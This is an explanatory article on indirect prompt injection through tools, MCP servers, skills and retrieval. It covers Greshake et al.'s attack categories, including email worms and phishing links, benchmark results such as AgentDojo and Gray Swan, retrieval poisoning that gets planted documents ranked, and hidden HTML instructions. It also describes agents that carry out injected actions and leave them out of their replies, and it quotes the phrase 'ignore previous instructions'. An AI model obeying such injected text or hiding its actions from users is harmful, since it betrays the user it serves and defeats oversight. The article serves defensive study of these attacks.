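# Prompt injection through tools, plugins and API integrations: how it spreads misinformation and hidden malware

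## How language models use tools, and how outside text can give them orders

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces more text. The attacker, who may be the software's user or an outsider, puts instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them against the developer's intentions. The damage used to be small because a chatbot could only answer. Since 2023, companies have connected models to web browsers, mailboxes, databases and command lines, so a model now takes in a lot of text written by strangers and can act on it. An attacker can use this to bias the information a user gets or to get malware onto the user's machine.

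*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts a standalone model, which turns one input into one output, with an agent, which keeps information across sessions, plans in several steps and operates things like file systems and payment services. In Chu's view, a filter on input and output covers the standalone model. With an agent, each new ability gives an attacker more to exploit.

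### The agent loop

A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a web search or an email client. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only outputs a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation.

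Suppose a buyer at a small firm asks an assistant to summarise the web page of a supplier, an invented company called Alder Paper.

1. The assistant's software assembles one long text: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the buyer's request. This is the context window, all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output.
2. The model outputs a request to call the browser with the address of Alder's page.
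3. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the context window. Text that arrives this way is tool output.
4. The software runs the model again on the longer text. The new output may be the summary, or it may be another tool call, say to open Alder's page on delivery terms, in which case the cycle repeats.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in an OpenAI coding agent. One turn can take many rounds of model output and tool calls before the agent replies to the user. The next turn's prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls, so anything that comes in at step 3 can still be there several questions later.

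Now suppose someone at Alder has added a line to the page asking AI assistants to describe Alder's delivery as the fastest in the region. That line is an injected instruction, and it enters the same context window as the buyer's request. No component has malfunctioned, since the browser fetched the page the buyer wanted. If the summary then praises the delivery, the buyer, who never saw the line, will assume the praise is the assistant's own finding.

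### Who writes the text, and where the code runs

Developers connect models to the outside world in several ways, and the ways differ in whose words reach the model.

| Integration | What it is | Who writes the text the model reads | Where any code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| API integration | A link that a developer builds to a function or online service, through its application programming interface (API) | The developer describes the tool; the service, or whoever's data it holds, supplies the results | In the developer's application or on the service's machines |
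| Plugin | A third-party add-on that gives a model new tools or instructions | The plugin's author; results may also carry other people's text | On the author's servers or the user's machine, depending on the product |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard | The server's author writes the descriptions; results may also carry other people's text | On the user's computer or on a remote machine |
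| Skill | A package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability | The skill's author | Wherever the agent runs commands, often the user's machine |
| Retrieval | A search of the web or a document collection that puts the results in the context window | Whoever wrote the pages or documents | On the search provider's or developer's machines; the retrieved text needs no code of its own |

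The location of a tool's code is a poor guide to who wrote the text it returns. A tool that a developer defines for Claude runs in the developer's own application, while Anthropic runs web search and web fetch on its own servers. Web search and web fetch are trustworthy programs, but their purpose is to return text written by people nobody has vetted.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a user add tools from many authors at once. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The AI application, which the standard calls the host, connects to one or more servers. Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed prompt injection from the start, notes that despite the name, MCP servers are usually programs people install on their own computers. Each server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools as well as their results. The host combines the tools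 of all connected servers into one registry for the model, which can call them automatically based on the context and the user's request (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*).

The standard prevents a server from reading the whole conversation or looking into other servers. It does not limit what a server's text can do once the host has placed it in the context window, and it leaves the handling of that text to the application. A server can also label a tool, for instance as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) classes these labels as hints that are not guaranteed to describe the tool accurately, and applications must distrust them unless they trust the server.

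### A name borrowed from databases

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text but obeyed a command inside it instead of translating it. This happened even when the instructions warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, but Willison's post popularized it. Within the week people were experimenting with a recruitment firm's Twitter bot, built to reply cheerfully to any mention of remote work. One of them got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

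Willison had SQL injection in mind. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting the name a visitor types into a line of SQL. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command, which the database then executes. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this by writing a parameterised query, such as `select * from users where username = ?`, and sending the name separately. The database then treats whatever replaces the question mark as a name, even if it looks like a command.

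Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. One OpenAI model already had both slots, but injection still worked through the data slot. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that the remedies for older exploits had no reliable counterpart for prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison judged that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

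In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model processes everything in its context window the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers use role labels to mark their own instructions, the user's words and tool output, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the labels are part of the same stream of tokens as the text they mark, so they influence the model's predictions without strictly limiting them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They found that models represent text written in a user's style mostly as the user's, even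 when it is labelled as tool output.

Training can make a model ignore injected instructions more often, but no one has found a defence for the context window that works for every possible input, as parameterised queries do against SQL injection. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This is a judgement about how models are currently designed, not a proof, but three years of failed attempts give it some weight.

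David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers deciding which tools to connect should therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Systems that separate control from data outside the model start from this assumption.

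A second objection to the SQL comparison is that prompt injection can do wider damage. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that SQL injection mostly harms the database, whereas prompt injection can trigger any action the application has permission to take. It can also arrive in an image or a sound recording, if the model accepts those.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

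In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions, as people did with the Twitter bot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model will read while serving someone else, and the user becomes the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the system. Brodt and colleagues note that indirect injection is also easy to scale, since one doctored page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

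Willison (2024) objects to the common use of "jailbreaking" as a synonym for prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training to get it to produce something its makers taught it to refuse, and it doesn't require the mixing of trusted and untrusted text that prompt injection depends on. The two can occur together, and Brodt and colleagues treat them as successive stages of one attack, in which injection gets the instruction into the context window and jailbreaking overcomes any refusal.

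An injected instruction is often harmless in itself. In a hidden line, Alder instructs the model to write a favourable sentence about delivery times, which any model would do for a user in the paper trade who requested it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against an instruction like that, because the only problem is who wrote it.

### The threats that Greshake and colleagues foresaw

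Until early 2023, most discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives in text that an application retrieves from outside. They argued that processing such text resembles running a stranger's code.

The researchers tested the idea on three kinds of system. The first was a mock assistant they built on OpenAI's models, with search, email, an address book and a small memory, all filled with prepared content. The second was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open beside it in the browser. For this test, they put their instructions in invisible comments on local pages so that the public wouldn't encounter them. The third was GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. Bing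 Chat would end a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. In most cases, the injected instruction kept working for the rest of the conversation. The tests showed that the attack was possible on a handful of systems, but not how often it would succeed, and the Copilot version was much less effective inside larger programs.

The paper sorts the possible harms into six categories. Information gathering means extracting a user's private data. In one Bing Chat session, the injected text contained only an instruction to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model generated its own approach to getting a supposed journalist to give a name. Fraud covers phishing and fake offers that reach the user through a search assistant, which the user may trust more than an email. Intrusion means gaining a lasting hold on the system,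 for example by saving the injected text in the assistant's memory, where a later session reads it again. Attacks on availability make the assistant slow or useless, or quietly corrupt its search queries. The other two categories are manipulated content and malware.

In a manipulated-content attack, the assistant gives the user a summary or search answer that is false, slanted or missing certain sources. A reader can check an ordinary dishonest web page against other pages, but an injected instruction can also change how the model reports those other pages. Greshake and colleagues saw Bing Chat run further searches for evidence to support the injected claim, and misreport the results or select among them. When they gave it descriptions of conservative or liberal users to agree with, without naming any topics, its answers leaned the same way on a series of political questions. They expected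 the danger to be greatest where answers are hardest for the user to check, as with long documents or sources in a foreign language.

The malware category covers two ideas. In the simpler one, the model distributes malware by recommending a link to a harmful site or slipping one into an otherwise normal answer. When the researchers asked Bing Chat only to get the user to follow a link, it presented the link as an urgent browser security update.

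A prompt can itself be malware. A model carries out the instructions in an injected prompt much as a processor carries out those in a computer virus, so the prompt can do some of the same things without a conventional program. In the mock assistant, an incoming email contained instructions to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them. If a recipient had a similar assistant, it would forward the message in turn, which is how a computer worm spreads. An attacker can also store such a prompt in a web page or a skill, and a scanner that looks only for harmful program code will not detect it.

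Brodt and colleagues call prompts of this kind "promptware". The term excludes conventional exploits that happen to hit an application that contains a model. These prompts are less reliable than programs, because a model may follow an injected prompt on one occasion and ignore it on the next, whereas a processor executes every instruction it receives. The email worm also needs an assistant that both reads incoming mail and sends mail without anyone's approval.

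## From injected text to a wrong tool call

Text in a calendar entry, an email or a web page can trigger a tool call only by changing what the model outputs next. The following notation shows which part of this process the attacker controls.

### The next action as a function

Let $T_u$ stand for the user's task, $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for the agent's tool calls, and $O_i$ for the output of call $C_i$. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, treat the model $M$ as a function that works out the next call from the task and everything that has happened so far:

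$$C_{t+1} = M(T_u, (C_1, O_1), \dots, (C_t, O_t))$$

When the model needs no more tools, it writes its final reply from the same list. Now suppose an attacker has altered one output, so that $O'_t$ arrives in place of $O_t$:

$$C'_{t+1} = M(T_u, (C_1, O_1), \dots, (C_t, O'_t))$$

The attacker changes only the last entry in the list and needs no access to the model, the task or the earlier steps. The altered output stays in the list, and the output of the wrong call is added to it, so every later call and the final reply depend on both.

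Models can give different outputs for the same input, so *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the next action as a random draw, $A_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t+1})$, where $H_{t+1}$ is the history (the task plus all earlier actions and outputs) and $\pi$ gives each possible action its probability. An injected instruction changes the history and so makes actions that serve the attacker's task, $T_m$, more likely. The probability may rise from almost nothing to 90%, or only to 1%, so researchers have to run an attack many times to know how well it works.

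He and colleagues judge whether an attack succeeded with a test $\Phi_{T_m}(\tau)$, which equals 1 if the whole run $\tau$ achieves the attacker's task. In practice, the test is a small program that looks for the tool calls the attacker wanted and, where it can, checks their result, for instance whether a new event is in the calendar.

Making the model ignore $O_t$ would be no use, because the assistant could not then look up an address and write to it. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language should determine who gets the email. If the agent instead follows an instruction on the page to email Carol, it lets the page determine something the user never left to it. A user who asks an agent to complete every item on a to-do list that strangers can edit has let those strangers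 choose the tasks, and He and colleagues don't try to defend against that case. A defence has to let tool output supply facts for the user's task without letting it set new tasks, but a lot of ordinary text does some of both.

### A calendar entry that adds a meeting

Suppose the buyer from the Alder Paper example asks the assistant, "When am I free on Thursday?" Alder's sales representative has sent the buyer an invitation for that day. The invitation's description ends with a request for AI assistants to add a catalogue review on Friday at three.

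| Step | Ordinary invitation | Invitation with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| User's task, $T_u$ | Find the free hours on Thursday | The same |
| First call, $C_1$ | Read Thursday's events | The same |
| First output, $O_1$ or $O'_1$ | Three meetings and their descriptions | The same three meetings, with the added line in one description |
| Next action | No further call | Create an event on Friday at three |
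| Next output | None | Confirmation that the event exists |
| Final reply | The free hours | The free hours, perhaps with a mention of the new meeting |

The two runs are identical until the first output arrives. The second call is well formed, with a real tool and a valid date, and the assistant makes it with the buyer's permissions. The calendar service cannot distinguish it from a call the buyer wanted.

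He and colleagues class this as a control-flow attack because the attacker's task needs a tool that the user's task did not. In a data-flow attack, the agent uses only the tools it needed anyway, but the attacker changes their inputs. If the buyer had asked the assistant to book a call with Alder, the added line could have changed the time or the guest list. The agent would then create one event, as the buyer expected, but with the wrong details. He and colleagues consider data-flow attacks harder to stop because removing unneeded tools does not help.

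### Why the model goes along with it

Developers train models to follow instructions, and in ordinary use many of those instructions come in documents. A user may give the assistant an installation guide or a manager's list of corrections and expect the assistant to follow it. Developers therefore cannot train the model to ignore every instruction in a document.

Trusted and untrusted text share one context window, which adds to the problem. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call this mixing "context flattening" in *Silent Egress*. They note that some assistants fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation, so web text may enter the context window without anyone asking for it.

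In the formula above, $M$ receives the text of $O_t$ but not the identity of its author. A role label is only a hint of who that is. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every tool-layer attack to a single cause, misplaced trust in the source of a text. Chu sorted the papers alone, and a second reader might have found more than one cause, but the result is what one would expect from a system that has to infer authority from wording.

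### Training models to rank their sources

Developers have tried to train models to give the labels more weight. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above tool output. They build training conversations in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and train the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. In the notation above, they push $M(\dots, O'_t)$ towards $M(\dots, O_t)$. StruQ, a related method that Yu and colleagues describe, marks data with a special separator and fine-tunes the model to distinguish that data from instructions.

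In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee planted instructions in the tool outputs of four models working on simulated everyday tasks. When the planted text just stated the attacker's task, the models carried it out in 2.7 to 3.9% of trials. The rate was 3.5% for GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 as its first model with hierarchy training. When the text posed as an urgent note from the user, the rate rose to 19.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 41.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

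Lee and colleagues explain that a model treats a bare command in tool output as data to report, but it has also learned to obey the user. The ranking therefore gives an attacker a reason to make injected text look like it came from a higher-ranked source, such as the user. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models represent text in a user's style mostly as the user's own. The study did not include a version of GPT-4o-mini without the training, so we can't tell how much the training contributed to the low figure, and all four models are now old. The difference in results between the two kinds of text is still informative because the attacker's task was the same in both.

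Training also leaves models vulnerable to attacks that don't rely on imitation. A model learns the boundary from a finite set of examples, and attackers write their text after training ends. He and colleagues found that many defences almost completely stopped the familiar "ignore previous instructions" wording but gave limited protection against text that read like part of a routine workflow. Developers can add the new wording to the next round of training, but Yu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is expensive and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Training a model to reject all instructions in tool output would also stop it from following the installation guide when the user wants it to.

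### Measuring attack success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the model does what the injected instruction asks. Over $n$ runs $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi_{T_m}(\tau_i)$$

Many researchers measure it with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank (16 user tasks), a Slack workspace (21), a travel service (20) and an office suite with email and calendar (40). The user tasks include scheduling a meeting and emailing a manager. The benchmark pairs the user tasks in each setting with a list of attacker's tasks, and the version Lee and colleagues used has 949 pairs. For each pair, the software plants the injected instruction in something the agent will read, runs the agent, and checks whether the attacker's task succeeded.

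A second measurement, utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers need it because an agent too weak to complete any task, even the attacker's, would have a perfect ASR of zero. Yu and colleagues divide ASR by utility under attack to get the number of successful attacks per completed task.

An average over AgentDojo depends heavily on its mix of tasks, since the office suite supplies 560 of the 949 task pairs. Using their own attack, Lee and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out the attacker's task in 48% of trials overall, but the rate was 100% in the Slack trials and only 28% in the office ones. They suggest that the office tasks are longer and give the agent more chances to pass over the injected instruction.

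The score is also weak evidence about false or slanted answers. He et al. leave out attacks that change only the text of a reply, such as biasing a review of a research paper. AgentDojo includes an attack of this kind, in which the agent must tell the user to visit a particular hotel, but most of its attacks aim at a tool call.

Scores from before 2025 are out of date because developers have since replaced the tested models several times. Newer scores can also mislead if the test uses a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

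### How well current models resist

Public competitions go beyond a fixed list of attacks by paying people to invent new ones. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran one for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios, which included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer's screen. An attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. That rate combines beginners with experts and first tries with refined ones, so it doesn't predict how often a particular attacker would succeed.

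Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its competitions, covering 37 scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic published results from the benchmark in September 2026 in the system card (the report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

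Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, since those tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

The same system card reports tests in which the attacker had much more help. Several use Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through practice. The figures below are for Fable 5.1 without its special safeguards against prompt injection.

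| Test | Conditions | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 attempts per scenario, after practice on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | The same number of attempts, after longer practice on more varied attacks | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
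| Web browsing | 10 attempts per scenario, using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

One model's attack success rate thus ranges from 0.07% to 57%, depending on the task and the attacker. Anthropic calls the coding tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact system they face or get 200 tries at it without being noticed, so the 57% is best read as a stress test. The 0.1% on the benchmark, however, comes from attacks that were already fixed when the model was tested.

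Fable 5.1 hands coding requests that trip its cybersecurity filter to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users of the product are exposed to both models. All the successful coding attacks came through the older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This does not show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune, because the filter had already sent the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8.

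Models also differ in which kinds of task leave them most vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. In the Shade tests, Fable 5.1 was weakest at coding and resisted attacks well when it used a graphical interface. A company therefore cannot use a model's score on one kind of task to predict how it will do on another.

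### What a small rate means over many attempts

An attack that works 1% of the time sounds tolerable, but attackers rarely stop at one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. With $p = 0.001$, 100 attempts give a chance of about 10%.

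Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates are usually lower than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% of single strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the reported rates are 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but VentureBeat reports 78.6%.

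The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a single task succeed at least once in only about 43% of cases, because every attempt on an immune task fails. For the same average, any variation between tasks lowers the chance of at least one success.

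An attacker who sees the agent's response can improve the next attempt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. But repeated failures may also alert someone, as Anthropic notes, and end the series early.

If an email containing injected text goes to 1,000 inboxes and each recipient's assistant has a 1% chance of following it, the expected number of victims is 10, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Dependence only changes how much the actual number varies from one email to another. If everyone uses the same model, for example, one wording may fail on almost all recipients' assistants while another works on a large share of them.

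### Whether the user finds out

The buyer in the calendar example might learn about the unwanted meeting from the assistant's reply. ASR does not measure this, so Lee and colleagues divide successful attacks into overt ones, where the final reply reveals the attacker's task or its effects, and covert ones, where it does not. The overt and covert success rates add up to the ASR.

To tell covert attacks from overt ones, the researchers gave GPT-4o the user's task, the attacker's task and the final reply, and asked whether the reply gave the attack away. Human reviewers then checked 500 successful attacks and judged 201 of them covert. GPT-4o judged 198 covert, so the automatic judge seems reliable enough.

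Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks to see what the agent did just after the attacker's task. In 71% of the overt cases, it went straight to its final reply. In 68% of the covert cases, it first went back to work on the user's request. They attribute this to the agent ending its loop with a reply about whatever it did last. An agent can therefore leave the attacker's task out of its reply without intending to deceive, because it has since finished something else.

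In one recorded run, the user asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, to plan a five-day trip to Paris and London. After comparing the Paris hotels, the agent followed an injected instruction to create a calendar event about booking a room at an unrelated hotel. It then looked up hotels in London and replied with a budget and a recommendation for each city, but did not mention the calendar event.

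Lee and colleagues also designed an attack to produce this pattern on purpose. They ran it on all 949 AgentDojo pairs, here without any defence:

| Model | Attacker's task carried out | Carried out and absent from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |

On three of the four models, the reply hid most of the successful attacks. An older attack succeeded almost as often on Llama, at 32.1%, but was covert in only 2.6% of trials. Users may therefore be much less likely to notice one attack than another with a similar success rate. Lee and colleagues also found this difference on InjecAgent, another benchmark, where they ran 544 data-theft trials on Llama. The reply revealed all 250 of the older attack's successes, while 161 of the new attack's 213 successes were covert.

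A user may still have reason to suspect a covert attack. Under the new attack, Qwen3-235B completed only 35% of the users' own tasks correctly, compared with 90% without an attack, and a user may well notice a bad answer. The buyer would also see the catalogue review when they opened Friday's calendar. The study covers single requests to agents that show only a final reply, so it does not show how often people would catch the attack over a longer conversation or with an assistant that displays its steps.

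Lan and colleagues also found that a model's final reply often doesn't reveal what the model did. They asked a small Qwen model 480 times to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send out private data. The model sent the data in about 89% of runs, and checks on the final reply missed 95% of these leaks. The researchers had put the private data directly in the context window, which made it easy to steal, and the model was far weaker than current ones. Frontier models follow injected instructions less often, but they can also be made to leave the action out of their reply. Attacks in Gray Swan's competition had to be hidden from the user to count as successes, and 8,648 succeeded.

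## How injected text gets retrieved from the web and from document collections

AgentDojo puts the injected instruction where the agent will read it. An outsider who puts up a web page or sends an email has no such guarantee. The attack works only if the assistant's software picks out that text from everything else it could have picked, and the model then obeys it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

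An attack success rate from AgentDojo estimates only how often a model follows injected instructions once it has read them. If a model follows 1% of the injected instructions it reads, and a planted page reaches it for one question in 20, the attack succeeds for one question in 2,000.

Sometimes the attacker can skip retrieval. A user who asks for a summary of the page on screen has already chosen the page, as in Greshake and colleagues' tests of Bing Chat. Similarly, a link that writes to an assistant's memory works once the user clicks it. But when the user asks an open question, the planted text has to compete with every other document on the subject.

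### From a question to the top few documents

Many systems search a document collection with an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.

1. Before anyone asks anything, the software computes a vector for every document and stores it.
2. When a question arrives, the software computes its vector with the same model. An agent may reword the question first.
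3. The software scores each document $d$ against the question $q$, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

4. The software copies the $K$ highest-scoring documents into the context window, where $K$ is a small number such as 3 or 5.

Suppose the buyer's firm has a shared folder where suppliers can upload documents. Alder's sales representative uploads a note asking AI assistants to recommend Alder. The buyer then asks how quickly the suppliers deliver and what they charge for delivery. In this toy version, the three numbers in each vector measure how much a text concerns delivery, prices and instructions to AI assistants. The question's vector is (3, 1, 0), and $K$ is 3.

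| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question | Enters the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch Paper's delivery terms | (2, 1, 0) | 0.99 | Yes |
| The buyer's notes on late deliveries | (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 | Yes |
| Cedar Paper's order form | (2, 2, 0) | 0.89 | Yes |
| Cedar Paper's price list | (1, 3, 0) | 0.60 | No |
| Alder's planted note | (1, 0, 4) | 0.23 | No |

Alder's note ranks too low to reach the model because it is mostly about something the buyer didn't ask about, not because a filter caught it. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, none with a clear meaning on its own, but the ranking works the same way.

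To be retrieved, a planted document has to score higher than the $K$-th best genuine one, which scores 0.89 in this example. That threshold depends on the rest of the collection. If the folder held only the last three documents in the table, the software would copy all three, including Alder's note at 0.23, because it takes the top three however low their scores are. A system can set a minimum score to prevent this. Without one, a planted document is most likely to be retrieved on subjects that the collection otherwise barely covers.

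### Separating the bait from the order

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often planted text ranks high enough to be retrieved. They used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks, on subjects that include medicine, finance and fact-checking. The collections range from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 questions, planted one document per question, and checked whether it reached the top five results. The document told the model to answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked. On its own, this text never reached the top five in any collection.

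The researchers then built the planted document from two pieces of text. One carries the injected instruction, and the other serves only to make the document more similar to a chosen question so that it gets retrieved. In seven of the collections, the document reached the top five results almost every time. Two collections were harder, one of web search passages and one of debate arguments, but a somewhat longer retrieval text typically raised the rate above 80%. On the debate arguments, the strongest earlier method that works without access to the embedding model's internals reached only about 20%.

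The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, as in the toy ranking. In a medical collection where the attack never failed, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64. Among the web search passages, the same average was 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed.

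The attacker in this study could not see the collection and could add only one document to it. The attacker had to choose the question in advance, but could send up to about 150,000 texts per question to the embedding model to see their vectors. This cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding model, so money is not much of an obstacle, but guessing the right embedding model may be. Chang and colleagues compared eight embedding models on one collection of financial questions. When the retrieval text was made for the model in use, the planted document reached the top five for at least 90% of questions. But text made for any of the other seven models reached the top five of OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time.

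### What the model did with the planted email

To test the whole chain, Chang and colleagues gave agents one Enron employee's mailbox from a public archive of the company's email. They generated ten questions the employee might ask, such as how a certain kind of deal gets confirmed. They planted one email for each question and repeated every test five times. The figures below are for the version of the attack that did best overall.

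| What the planted email tried to get done | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give the user a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the injected instruction into an outgoing email, as a worm does | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals access keys, with one agent doing all the work | 2% | 22% |
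| Run the same kind of script, with the work split among several agents | 80% | 36% |

The planted email reached the top five at least 98% of the time in every row, so the differences come almost entirely from what the models did after reading it. GPT-4o hardly ever ran the script when a single agent handled everything, but it did so in 80% of runs when several agents shared the work, which is the paper's headline result. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent that runs code sees only a request from another agent it trusts, without the email or the user's question. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant behaves when it works alone.

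The phishing-link test shows the effect of both factors. With the earlier retrieval method, the email reached GPT-4o for 56% of questions and the attack succeeded in 38% of runs, or roughly 68% of those in which the model could have read the email. When the researchers put the instruction directly in the context window, it succeeded 77% of the time. Ten questions are too few to distinguish 68% from 77%, and most of the earlier method's disadvantage came from retrieval. But in all the other email tests, the earlier method got the email into the top five every time. One person's mailbox seems to be an easier target than a large reference collection.

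GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and current models follow injected instructions much less often. But a separate embedding model determines how often injected text is retrieved, so a company that upgrades its chat model and keeps its search system will still retrieve that text as often as before.

Chang and colleagues also tried three defences at the retrieval stage. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced retrieval of the planted documents by less than 10% in most collections, and masking random words in the documents made almost no difference. A filter for unnatural-looking text picked out the planted documents at first, but failed once the researchers adapted the attack to it. They did not test systems that combine vectors with keyword matching, systems that use another model to re-rank the results, or public search engines, which rank pages by much more than similarity.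 The finding of near-certain retrieval therefore applies to one common kind of search and can't be extended to the web as a whole.

### Text that a model reads and a person doesn't

An AI assistant's software often reads the file behind a web page, which contains a lot of text that never appears on the screen. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 15,387 instructions to AI systems from 11,722 web pages and found that about 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors.

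About half were in response headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of the page. Others were in programmers' comments or in the metadata that search engines and link previews use. Some were in the body of the page, hidden by its styling. Emails often use the same markup as web pages, so they can hide text in the same way. In a laboratory test, Gibney hid text this way in email given to a summariser with no protection against injection (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*).

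Images can also contain injected instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page that draws its instruction as a picture while loading, so only software that reads text in images would pick it up. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text, so they would have missed such instructions.

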